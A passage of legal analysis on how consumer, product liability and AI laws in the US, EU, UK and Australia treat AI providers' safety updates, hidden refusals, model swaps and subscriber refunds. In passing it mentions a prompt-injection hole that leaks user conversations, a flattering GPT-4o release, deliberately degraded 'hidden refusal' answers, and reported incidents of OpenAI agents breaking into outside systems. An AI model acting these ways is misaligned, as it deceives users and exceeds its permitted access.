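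The provider's better defence is that people expect these refusals. ZwillGen notes that developers uniformly design current models to withhold dangerous information, and the ACLU points out that OpenAI publishes a "model spec" describing many of the limits on ChatGPT. An open refusal also doesn't mislead users, because they can see that the model hasn't answered.

The main legal risk comes from hidden refusals, where the model gives a deliberately vague or incomplete answer while appearing to do its best. A provider might prefer this design because an open refusal shows an attacker where the limits are. But the design matches the FTC's test very closely. According to ZwillGen, the agency asks whether a provider set out to "intentionally produce a worse output" to serve some other aim. To avoid this risk, a provider using hidden refusals would have to tell everyone that answers on some biological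 topics may be incomplete, though it would not have to say which answers.

Crisis messages for distressed users fall under neither exception, because talking about suicide is lawful and unrelated to cybersecurity. They still look fairly safe legally, because users can see them. A helpline number above a full answer leaves the answer intact. If the message replaces the answer, a nurse who asked about overdose thresholds can tell that she got less than she requested. Silently rerouting her to a more cautious model would be riskier, though the FTC could already challenge that as ordinary deception if the app still displayed the name of the model she had selected.

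The FTC's proposal targets the correction of biased outputs. Its main example is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct "historical injustices", and it refers elsewhere to "so-called 'equity'". Much of what engineers call bias correction does not distort factual answers. The ACLU describes a LinkedIn recommendation algorithm that promoted men over women because men hunted for jobs more aggressively, whatever their qualifications. ZwillGen cites early facial recognition, which developers trained mostly on white men's faces. It worked badly for other people until developers broadened the data. Fixing either fault makes the product more accurate, so it should be lawful under the FTC's own reasoning.

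A loan model could give the FTC a stronger case. Suppose a lender asks it which applicants are likeliest to repay, and the developer has secretly adjusted it so that predicted repayment rates are equal across groups, even where this makes the predictions less accurate. The lender would want to know. But the FTC doesn't distinguish this kind of adjustment from the LinkedIn kind, so a developer can't be sure which kind an investigator would see. The National Consumer Law Center accuses the agency of treating any attempt to address bias as a loss of accuracy in *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), a coalition of nine civil rights groups asked the agency to withdraw the proposal.

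The ACLU also uses footnote 40 to argue against the FTC. Discrimination in hiring or housing is illegal conduct, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. If consumers don't expect unprotected content from a model, they have no reason to expect unlawful discrimination from it, so preventing discrimination can't deceive them. This argument is strong for tools that help make decisions about people, but weaker for a chatbot answering a question about history, because the answer is speech.

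### Whether a model has a neutral setting

ZwillGen denies that a model has a default behavior, although the word "steering" implies one. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict text from enormous amounts of writing, and the result reflects whatever that writing contained. Developers then train it to answer questions, partly by collecting people's judgements about which answers are better, and the model's accuracy is a product of this steering.

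Some questions also have no best answer to steer away from. ZwillGen asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the twentieth century. All chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. Two completed the list with Henry Ford and the other with Albert Einstein, and neither list could be called deceptive.

This objection rules out a general duty to give the best output, but the FTC doesn't need one. If a company advertises that it never adjusts answers for political reasons, and its training instructions show that it does, the agency only has to compare the advertisement with the instructions. Sayyed recommends limiting the theory to claims like this one, which an investigator can verify. Another example is a claim that a system consulted the sources it named.

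The same narrowing would answer much of the free speech objection. In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the three groups argue that if the FTC applied its theory to newspapers, a newspaper that put an undisclosed ideology ahead of accuracy would have to change its editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer that satisfied a federal agency. The groups rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as protected expression. They accept that the FTC may police AI companies' marketing, billing and data practices.

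Szóka and colleagues recall that the FTC declined to answer a similar question in 2004, when a petition asked it to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. Timothy Muris, then the chairman, replied that he couldn't evaluate the petition without evaluating the news itself.

Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to respond that it is regulating misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. Courts haven't settled the matter, and Sayyed notes that one justice in *Moody* raised AI as an open question. But the FTC's examples all point in one political direction, which makes it easier for a company to argue that the agency is punishing a viewpoint.

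If choosing a model's answers is protected expression, then so is choosing its refusals, and the FTC would struggle to challenge a safety update that adds them. A company could also use this free speech argument against a state that ordered it to make its model refuse certain requests.

Some commenters wanted the FTC to improve the proposal rather than abandon it. Sayyed agrees that people who consult AI on consequential decisions deserve to know if it pursues aims materially different from the ones they expect. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, calls the integrity of AI systems a consumer protection issue in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), and criticises the proposal for looking only at what AI companies do themselves. ICLE shares the FTC's preference for national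 rules over a patchwork of state ones, but thinks the proposal needs substantial revision.

### Colorado and the preemption argument

Colorado revised its law through Senate Bill 26-189 on 14 May 2026, seven weeks before the FTC's proposal (Inside Privacy, 2026). The FTC says the revised law has the same problem as the original, because an AI company may still be liable for discrimination that results from a customer's use of its product. The agency is concerned that a company facing this liability will alter its model's outputs to protect itself.

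Even if that prediction is right, Colorado doesn't require companies to hide the alteration. A company could adjust its model to comply with state law and tell its users that it had done so. It would then be obeying both laws, since the FTC accepts that adequate disclosure prevents deception. Sayyed thinks this defeats the preemption argument on its own terms, and ICLE knows of no state AI law that makes complying with the FTC Act impossible.

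The FTC has a fallback argument, because courts sometimes displace a state law that obstructs a federal purpose even if people can obey both laws. Arnold & Porter suggests the agency could argue that Colorado's law encourages hidden distortion by pressing companies to make changes that are difficult to disclose fully. Sayyed answers that a burdensome disclosure isn't a conflict, and his argument seems stronger. TechFreedom (2026) had warned the FTC in March that Section 5 "by its terms, preempts no state law", and that states may regulate unfair and deceptive practices unless their laws cannot coexist with the federal one.

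The argument would be far stronger against a state law that required steering and prohibited companies from mentioning it. It would pose little risk to a state law that required visible refusals or crisis messages. Spencer Fane warns that a later administration could use the same reasoning against state laws it disliked for opposite reasons.

### What weight the statement would have in court

A policy statement announces how an agency intends to use powers it already has. The law firm BCLP (2026) calls it the least binding form of agency guidance. A company can't be liable for violating the statement itself, so the FTC would have to sue under Section 5 and prove every element of deception.

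Judges would owe the FTC's reading little deference. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts have interpreted federal statutes for themselves. Under *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), they give limited weight to an agency's opinion on preemption if the agency skipped formal notice-and-comment procedures. The FTC invited comments in July, but that doesn't make the statement a rule. Sayyed explains that to bind the whole industry, the FTC would need to use the slower process that Congress prescribed for consumer protection rules, which includes informal hearings and judicial review.

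Courts take the FTC's 1983 letter on deception seriously, although it, like the 2026 proposal, is only a policy statement. But the FTC attached that letter to a decided case and has applied its framework for decades, while the 2026 proposal has no such history. According to Sayyed, the proposal's main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is one news report about an employee's remarks.

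Even a legally weak proposal can change what companies do. Arnold & Porter warns that any perceived bias in an AI system could prompt an FTC inquiry, which is expensive even for a company that would win in court. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and EFF fear "jawboning", in which officials use informal pressure to get results they couldn't lawfully order. Spencer Fane advises companies to list the aims their systems prioritise, compare them with their marketing, and prominently disclose any difference.

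## Consumer contract law in the European Union, the United Kingdom and Australia

Most American claims depend on what a provider said or left out. In the EU, a subscriber can also complain about the service she received, even if nobody misled her. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, the Digital Content Directive, covers sellers that change a digital service during a contract. The directive is older than ChatGPT, but its definition of a digital service includes any that lets a consumer "create, process, store or access data in digital form", which covers a chatbot.

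EU countries have had to apply the directive since January 2022. They may not make its rules stricter or looser except where it allows this, so a subscriber in Germany should have much the same rights as one in Portugal. Providers can't use the contract to take those rights away. Free users have them too if the provider uses their personal data for anything beyond running the service or obeying the law, such as training new models.

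### What a subscription has to deliver

Article 19 covers only changes that go beyond what conformity requires, so the duties in Articles 7 and 8 come first.

Article 7 covers what the particular contract promised. If the contract names a model or guarantees a number of messages, the service must include that model or that many messages. The service must also suit any special purpose that the customer mentioned before buying and the provider accepted, though customers who subscribe through a web page rarely agree on such a purpose with the provider.

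Article 8 sets a minimum standard that applies whatever the contract promised. The service must be fit for the purposes for which services of its type are normally used. It must also have the qualities and performance that are normal for that type and that consumers may reasonably expect. Advertising counts towards those expectations, unless the provider corrected the claim before the sale or can show that it couldn't have influenced the buyer. The service must also match any trial version, so someone who tried a model for a week before subscribing can point to how it behaved during the trial.

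A provider can sell something below this standard only if it tells the customer which characteristic falls short and the customer separately accepts the shortfall, for example by ticking a box. A general disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough.

For a subscription, these duties last as long as the contract. The subscriber has to produce evidence that the service falls short, but she doesn't have to prove when the fault arose or what caused it. Under Article 12, the provider has to prove that the service conformed during the contract. The European Union explains in the directive's recitals, which precede the articles and guide their interpretation, that sellers usually know better than customers why a digital service has gone wrong, which is certainly true of AI models.

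### When a safety update is part of conformity

Under Article 8, a provider must supply the updates needed to keep the service in conformity, including security updates, and tell subscribers about them. Article 19 doesn't apply to these updates, so the provider needs no reason in the contract and no advance notice, and subscribers get no special right to leave. Whether Article 19 applies to a safety update therefore depends on whether the update is needed for conformity. Article 8 lists security among the qualities of a service but doesn't mention safety.

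The clearest case is fixing a security hole, such as one that lets a malicious web page trick a chatbot into sending a user's stored conversations to a stranger. The recitals give a similar example of a shopping app that exposes customers' card details because the seller neglected data protection. That failure can be a lack of conformity, so a provider that closes such a hole is only meeting its existing duty.

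Updates that improve answers for the user also have a good claim. People use chatbots for information and advice, and a model that endorses every plan is bad at both. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it could have argued that it was restoring the quality subscribers had a right to expect. That version was bad enough for OpenAI to withdraw it within days, which would help answer the objection that the directive asks only for normal quality and that most chatbots flatter people a little.

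Other laws can also make an update necessary, because under Article 8, fitness depends partly on existing EU and national law and, where technical standards are missing, on industry codes of conduct. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks to the public. A provider could make the plausible but untested argument that a model without adequate safeguards is no longer fit for sale and therefore no longer conforms.

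A new safety classifier that blocks some biology questions is harder to treat as a change that conformity requires. The classifier protects people who might die in an epidemic, whereas Article 8 is about whether the service is good enough for the consumer who uses it. Her subscription already worked before the classifier was added, and now works slightly less well. If every competitor has a similar classifier, blocking a few legitimate questions is normal and probably doesn't breach Article 8. But a change that is compatible with conformity isn't necessarily required by it, so Article 19 probably applies. Oddly, a provider would then have more freedom to fix a leak of card numbers than to block help with a biological weapon.

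### The conditions in Article 19

A provider may make a change that conformity doesn't require if it meets these conditions:

1. The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
2. The change costs the consumer nothing extra.
3. The provider informs her of the change clearly and comprehensibly.
4. If the change harms her access or use in more than a minor way, the provider also tells her reasonably in advance, in a form she can keep, what will change and when. The notice must mention her right to leave or to keep the old version.

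The recitals give examples of valid reasons, such as a new technical environment, a growing number of users and "other important operational reasons". They don't mention safety, but they are only examples, and a court would be unlikely to reject the prevention of serious harm. Cost is a more doubtful reason. Dropping a model because it uses too many chips to serve a growing audience is close to one of the examples, but dropping it only to raise the profit margin is not. In either case, the contract must already include the reason.

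The second condition would stop a provider from moving a subscriber's model to a more expensive plan and calling the move a modification of the cheaper plan.

The third condition applies even to harmless changes and improvements, so a provider breaches Article 19 if it changes the service without telling consumers, unless the change is needed to keep the service in conformity. Taken literally, the rule covers every small retraining. *Terms of (Ab)Use* examined the terms of six AI services, and all six sets of terms let the provider change the service without notice. Under Article 22, such a term doesn't bind consumers where it conflicts with the directive.

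The fourth condition and the right to leave depend on whether the harm is more than minor. Judges should assess this objectively, considering the purpose of the service and the main features that are normal for its type. A slightly colder tone is probably minor in a general assistant, but it might not be in an app sold as a friend with a particular personality, because the personality is much of what people pay for.

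The advance notice must be on a "durable medium", meaning that it is addressed to the customer personally and she can store it unchanged, as with an email. A banner that disappears after one click doesn't qualify.

She can then end the contract free of charge within 30 days of receiving the notice or of the change, whichever is later. The provider must refund the unused part of her prepayment within 14 days of being told that she is leaving. It must also let her retrieve much of the content she created, in a commonly used format, so she may be able to take her stored prompts and drafts to a competitor.

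The right to leave does not apply if the provider lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that service still conforms. This exception works well for a new default personality, since the old one can stay in a menu. It is far less useful for safety updates, because leaving the dangerous version available would defeat their purpose, and it doesn't help much with cost-cutting, because the provider would have to keep running the expensive model.

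Article 19 has no exception for emergencies. A provider that discovers its model gives working instructions for a nerve agent can't wait two weeks to change it. The word "reasonably" allows some flexibility because, under the recitals, reasonableness depends on the circumstances. An email sent an hour before the change might be reasonable in an extreme case, but one sent the next morning would not be advance notice. The provider should still block the instructions at once. It would risk complaints and some refunds, but these matter far less than the danger, and a court is unlikely to order it to restore the old behaviour.

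The directive is less clear about changes that meet all these conditions but leave the service below the Article 8 standard. One recital says that consumers must expressly agree to foreseeable changes of this kind when they sign up. Another preserves the ordinary conformity remedies when a provider breaks the modification rules, which could imply that those remedies do not apply when the provider follows the rules. A cautious provider would assume that a subscriber can still ask for a price reduction.

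### Clauses that allow any change

The clause that permits the change must also be fair. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties that disadvantages the consumer. An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that let a seller alter the contract without a valid reason stated in it, or alter a product's characteristics without a valid reason.

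The annex is more lenient towards contracts with no fixed end date. A seller may reserve the right to change the terms of such a contract if it must give reasonable notice and the customer is free to leave. A change clause is therefore easier to defend in a rolling monthly plan than in a prepaid annual one.

An unfair term doesn't bind the consumer, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that national judges may not rewrite such a term to make it fair. So if a contract allows changes "for any reason, including safety" and a court strikes out the clause, the provider may lose its permission to make safety updates as well as other changes. A court would be more likely to uphold a separate clause for safety. OpenAI's terms list safety and security separately from routine product development, which should help, though courts differ in how readily they enforce the rest of a clause when part of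 it is unfair.

### A German subscriber loses her model

A woman in Berlin pays €240 for a year of an AI service, starting on 1 March. She chose it for one model, which she uses to edit her fiction. On 17 August the provider emails her to say that another model will replace that one on 31 August. The email explains the change and her right to end the contract.

Germany implemented Article 19 in section 327r of its Civil Code. Under section 308, a seller may reserve the right to change a promised service only if the change is reasonable for the customer. German courts have ruled against streaming services over one-sided changes.

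| Question | Replaced to save money | Replaced for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Does conformity require the change? | No | Possibly, if the old model endangered its users; probably not, if it endangered only other people |
| Does the contract give a valid reason? | Doubtful, unless it mentions something like a shortage of capacity | Yes, if it lists safety |
| Are two weeks enough? | Probably, since she can still leave for 30 days after the switch | Yes, and far less might be enough |
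| Can she leave with a refund? | Yes, if the new model is more than slightly worse | Yes, on the same condition, unless conformity required the change |
| Can she get the old model back? | Perhaps, if the switch left the service below standard | Very unlikely |

If she leaves on the day of the switch, six months remain and she gets a €120 refund. If she tries the new model and leaves on 30 September, the last day of the 30-day period, she gets €100. The refund is the same whether the provider changed the model for commercial or safety reasons, because the right to leave depends on the effect of the change.

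She may have trouble showing that the effect is more than minor. The replacement could be better at mathematics, coding and most kinds of writing but worse at imitating her style. A judge applying an objective test might decide that an ordinary user has lost little. Her case is stronger if the sales page recommended the old model for fiction, because she could then argue that the service no longer matches its description.

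The provider's motive matters more if she wants to stay. If the provider switched models to save money and the contract gave no valid reason for doing so, the switch was unlawful. If the switch also left the service below standard, she can ask for the old model back, unless the cost would be disproportionate. The cost of running a large model would be disproportionate for one novelist but might not be for 50,000 subscribers, especially if the provider still sells the same model to programmers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If the cost is disproportionate, she can ask for a lower price instead. If the service is now worth a quarter less, she gets back €5 a month, or €30 for the rest of the year.

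The same claim would probably fail after a safety replacement, because the provider would have a valid reason and could cite its legal duties and its possible liability for bringing back a dangerous model. So the directive lets a provider carry out a safety replacement but may make it pay to release customers who no longer want the service. A company with a million annual subscribers in her position would owe €120 million if they all left on the day of the switch, and €6 million if one in twenty did.

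### Unannounced changes and the Digital Fairness Act

A consumer can use the right to leave only if she knows about the change, and the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 helps with this. Under Article 7, a seller misleads by omission if it leaves out material information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, and this is likely to lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made. Hiding the information, or providing it unclearly or too late, also counts as a misleading omission if it is likely to have that effect.

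The directive applies during a contract as well as before it, and the decisions it protects include whether to keep a product and whether to exercise a contractual right. A provider that silently swaps a model may therefore mislead subscribers by depriving them of the chance to leave. The European test depends more directly than the FTC's on what the consumer needed to know, so it should cover more silent changes. It still wouldn't cover an adjustment too small to affect anyone's decision.

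EU countries must give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation and, where relevant, a price reduction or the right to end the contract. Authorities that act together across borders can also impose fines, and the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed to replace this directive with the Digital Fairness Act. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would keep the substance of the old rules but put them in a regulation, which applies directly without national legislation. This would let the Commission enforce the rules itself in the largest cross-border cases and fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The change could matter a lot for AI providers, because they tend to release the same update in every EU country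 at once.

The proposal would also prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. An app that displays one model's name while another model answers might break that rule. Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers* reports that digital contracts would also become easier to cancel. A companion proposal would amend the directives on consumer rights and electronic privacy, but not the Digital Content Directive, so Article 19 would apparently stay as it is.

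None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to take positions, and the regulation would apply only 12 months after it entered into force, so it is unlikely to bind any AI company before 2028. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcomed many of the proposal's ideas but left for later the question of how well it would protect people who use AI agents.

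### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom left the EU before the deadline for adopting the Digital Content Directive, so British subscribers have no equivalent of Article 19. Their main protection is the Consumer Rights Act 2015, which requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. If a seller has reserved the right to modify the content, section 40 requires the modified version to meet the same standards. The seller may add or improve features as long as the content still matches its description.

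Section 40 doesn't require a reason or advance notice, which makes an urgent safety update simpler in Britain than in Germany. Unlike the EU directive, the Act also lists safety as an aspect of quality, so a provider that repairs a harmful model can argue that the update improved the quality of what it sold. But if the provider described the subscription as access to a particular model, removing that model may mean the subscription no longer matches its description, even if the provider had a good reason to remove it.

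A subscriber who receives faulty digital content can ask the provider to repair or replace it. If that fails, she can ask for a price reduction of up to the full price. The Act doesn't otherwise let her end the contract for this kind of fault. Unless her contract says otherwise, a British annual subscriber who dislikes a model that still meets the standard has to wait until renewal to leave, while the German one may be able to leave within 30 days.

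Courts might also treat a chatbot as a service, because it runs on the provider's computers and the customer receives only its answers. The provider would then have to use reasonable care and skill, and some of what it told the customer about the service would become part of the contract. A carefully tested classifier would probably meet the standard of care even if it sometimes blocked the wrong request. In either case, the 2015 Act's unfair terms rules apply, and they closely follow the European rules on changes made without a valid reason.

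The new subscription rules in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 should start in January 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Consumer Law Revolution continues* (2026) describes how the start date moved from spring 2026 to spring 2027 before the government brought it forward in August. TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM* warned that month that the detailed regulations and guidance were still missing. In September the law firm Withers still gave January as the start date.

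According to TLT, the rules require clear information before sign-up, reminders before renewal payments, and online cancellation without unnecessary steps. Customers also get a new 14-day cooling-off period when a contract renews for a year or more. A message that appears briefly in an app won't count as a reminder, because the customer can't keep it.

The cooling-off period will help annual subscribers whose model changed during the previous year. The government expects providers to calculate refunds by the day where the price isn't linked to use, so someone who renews for £200 and cancels after ten days should lose about £5.50. Where a fee buys a set amount of use, the refund should reflect how much the customer has used. AI subscriptions with usage limits fall between the two, and a heavy user could get back much less.

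None of the duties that TLT lists applies to a change in the service itself. A provider that replaces a model in the sixth month of a contract doesn't have to send a reminder until renewal approaches, so these rules probably won't delay a safety update or alert customers to an unannounced change.

### Australia

Under the Australian Consumer Law, sellers must meet consumer guarantees that contracts can't exclude. Goods must be of acceptable quality, which includes being safe, and must match their description. Services must be provided with due care and skill and must suit any purpose the customer has made known. The law counts computer software as goods, but a chatbot that customers reach through a website looks more like a service. Many small businesses have these rights too, because the guarantees cover most purchases of up to A$100,000.

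The due care standard for services suits safety updates quite well. A provider that tests a classifier properly has probably met it, even if some customers get worse results. A provider that rushes out an untested update, or ignores a known danger for months, is more likely to have breached it. If the failure is major, the customer can end the contract and get a refund for the unused part of the service.

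Under Australian law, a term that lets only the seller change a service's characteristics may also be unfair. It is not unfair if the seller proves that it is reasonably necessary to protect the seller's legitimate interests. Preventing a model from helping criminals should count as such an interest, but a general power to substitute cheaper models would be harder to defend. Since November 2023, courts have been able to impose penalties for unfair terms as well as refuse to enforce them.

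### Microsoft adds Copilot

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel and online storage. In October 2024 Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced that existing subscribers would pay more when they renewed. The annual price rose from $109 to $159 for Personal and from $139 to $179 for Family.

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft in the Federal Court on 27 October 2025. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that two emails and a blog post gave subscribers a false choice between paying more for Copilot and cancelling. Microsoft also had "Classic" plans, which kept the old features at the old price without Copilot, but subscribers learned of them only after selecting "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC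 alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid these plans and misled about 2.7 million people.

If all those people had paid the annual difference once, the total would be between $108 million and $135 million. The real loss would be smaller, because some would have chosen Copilot anyway. The maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of $50 million, three times the benefit gained or, if a court can't determine that benefit, 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach. The ACCC is also seeking compensation for customers.

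Within days, Microsoft apologised, offered refunds and conceded that it "could have been clearer" about the plan without AI, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. That concession is not an admission that it broke the law. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled, and there seems to have been no settlement or penalty.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation of Microsoft on 27 July 2026. British subscribers received Copilot at no extra charge until their term ended, and Microsoft then moved them to a more expensive plan unless they opted out. The Next Web's *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (2026) gives the annual price of the Personal plan as £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without it. According to the CMA's *Microsoft* (2026), the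 agency is still gathering evidence, has made no finding and plans to publish an update by the end of the year. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* calls the case one of the first to apply British consumer law to the rollout of an AI product.

Both agencies object to how Microsoft described the options, not to Copilot or to Microsoft's decision to change a product that people were already paying for. The ACCC relied heavily on customers' reports and on forums such as Reddit, where people described what they had found while cancelling. Customers are much less likely to discover an unannounced change to a model's weights, because no page in their account shows it.

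The ACCC's allegations against Microsoft would apply quite directly to some model retirements. An example would be a provider that told subscribers to accept a new model or cancel, without disclosing that another plan still offered the old model at the same price. The allegations would not fit a provider that withdrew a dangerous model from every plan, because it would have no such alternative to disclose.

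## Laws and lawsuits that penalise leaving a model unsafe

The EU's rules on digital services protect the person who bought the subscription. If a chatbot helps a customer poison his neighbour, the neighbour has no claim under those rules because he has no contract with the provider. Product liability law, by contrast, covers anyone injured by a defective product, which gives providers a financial reason to make safety updates that their subscribers may not want.

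### A missing update as a defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, replaces the 1985 version. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and it counts software as a product. Recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers and covers software that people use over the internet, so keeping a model on its own computers doesn't exempt a provider.

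A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Manufacturers have a defence if the defect probably arose after they released the product. But under Article 11(2) the defence fails if the product is within the manufacturer's control and the defect comes from software, including an update, or from "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety". A manufacturer that can supply updates has control in this sense, and the provider of a hosted chatbot always can.

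Suppose a provider learns in March that its model sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine. Engineers have a fix by April, but it makes the model more cautious about every medical question, so the provider holds it back until July to avoid annoying subscribers. A man who follows the bad advice in May could argue that the product was defective without the update. The provider's terms of service couldn't exclude its liability. Clear warnings might affect how much safety he was entitled to expect, though, and his carelessness could reduce his compensation.

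He would also get help proving his case. If his claim is plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the provider refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if he shows that they are likely and technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The provider can rebut these presumptions, but would have to use its own records to do so.

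The directive covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data that people don't use for work. It doesn't compensate subscribers just because a model gets worse at writing fiction. Providers also aren't liable if the scientific knowledge available while they controlled the product was insufficient to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence.

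Releasing a better version doesn't by itself prove that the old one was defective. Without that rule, every safety update would look like an admission of a defect. However, a court may consider a recall or other safety intervention, so a cautious lawyer might still prefer to describe a withdrawal as routine.

The biggest uncertainty is whether bad advice counts as a defect. Recital 13 also excludes information from the definition of a product. In *Krone* (2021), a case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the writer meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was hurt, but the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that a chatbot's wrong answer does not make the chatbot defective either. The best reply for someone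 hurt by a chatbot's advice is that the newspaper only carried the advice, while the chatbot's software produced it, and the company designed and tested the software for that purpose.

The 1985 directive still governs products already on the market, which may include models released in November 2026. It isn't clear whether a major retraining turns an old model into a new product. This should matter less over time because companies replace their models often. OpenAI, for instance, released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April.

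### Corrective duties in the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act can require a provider to act before anyone is hurt, whereas product liability applies afterwards. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its "high-risk" system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, so Article 20 doesn't cover an ordinary chatbot subscription. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

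The rules on general-purpose models are more relevant to ChatGPT and Claude. They have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before that date into compliance. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk across the EU, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce these requests with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

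A Commission request to withdraw a model would give the provider a strong reason for the change under the Digital Content Directive, but might not excuse the provider from refunding people who had paid for the model in advance.

### Florida's case against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, four of them under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others include negligence, product liability and public nuisance. Florida alleges that OpenAI deceived consumers by:

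- assuring them that ChatGPT was safe, for example by telling parents that it "helps keep teens safe by default"
- advertising it for complex tasks, such as running a 2,000-acre farm, without mentioning that it makes mistakes
- claiming to test its safety adequately while undermining that testing for profit
- making it seem human through first-person pronouns and emotional language
- failing to warn about dangers such as self-harm, violence and addiction

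The claim about teenagers looks strongest because it is specific, it concerns something parents care about, and a court could check it against OpenAI's records of what its safeguards caught and missed. Florida also relies on OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which is much harder to prove false.

The argument about human language is weaker still. Florida cites an experiment in which participants had to guess which of two conversation partners was human, and picked GPT-4.5 more often than the real person. But someone who opens an app called ChatGPT knows that software is answering, even if she becomes attached to it.

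Florida's original requests would mostly change what OpenAI says and how it handles children's data. The state asked for a permanent ban on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them, and on collecting data from children under 13 without notice and verifiable parental consent. It also asked for damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation.

On 28 September Uthmeier went much further, requesting a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and to keep Florida's minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *"Stop calling it safe"*). The injunction would also target the chatbot's first-person language and stop it from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Uthmeier argues that OpenAI can't properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). His motion cites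 incidents in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems, including a breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

These requests would change the service people pay for. A 17-year-old subscriber in Miami would lose it entirely, and adults would get a chatbot that talks differently. The ban on new models could also delay safety updates if "new" included retrained versions of existing models. OpenAI would then need outside guardrails in place before it could, for instance, train a model to flatter people less. A court could avoid this by exempting changes that only reduce risk, though OpenAI and the state might disagree about which changes qualify.

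OpenAI failed to keep Florida's lawsuit in federal court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reported that a federal judge rejected "complete preemption", the idea that federal law governs an area so thoroughly that a state claim becomes a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides particular claims. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as "under deliberation", with no ruling on the injunction.

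Condon (2026), in *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, reported that several other states had subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT's users.

### The FTC asks about safety incidents

The FTC began a similar investigation in 2026. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, connected it to scrutiny of security incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic hadn't previously disclosed. On 14 October the agency sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are subpoenas it can use before deciding whether to sue, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

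Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) gives more detail from Curi's source. In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the FTC asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. It also planned to question other AI organisations and make executives testify. It has not accused either company of breaking the law.

The FTC asked for marketing materials along with incident records, which suggests that it wants to compare the two. If a company advertised strong safeguards while its staff knew they were failing, the agency could bring a fairly conventional deception case, like the one against Workado, without a new theory about how safe an AI model should be.

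This is in tension with the FTC's July proposal, under which hidden steering for safety might itself be deceptive. Companies could be investigated for having weak safeguards, or for using strong ones that they keep hidden.

### Lawsuits over deaths

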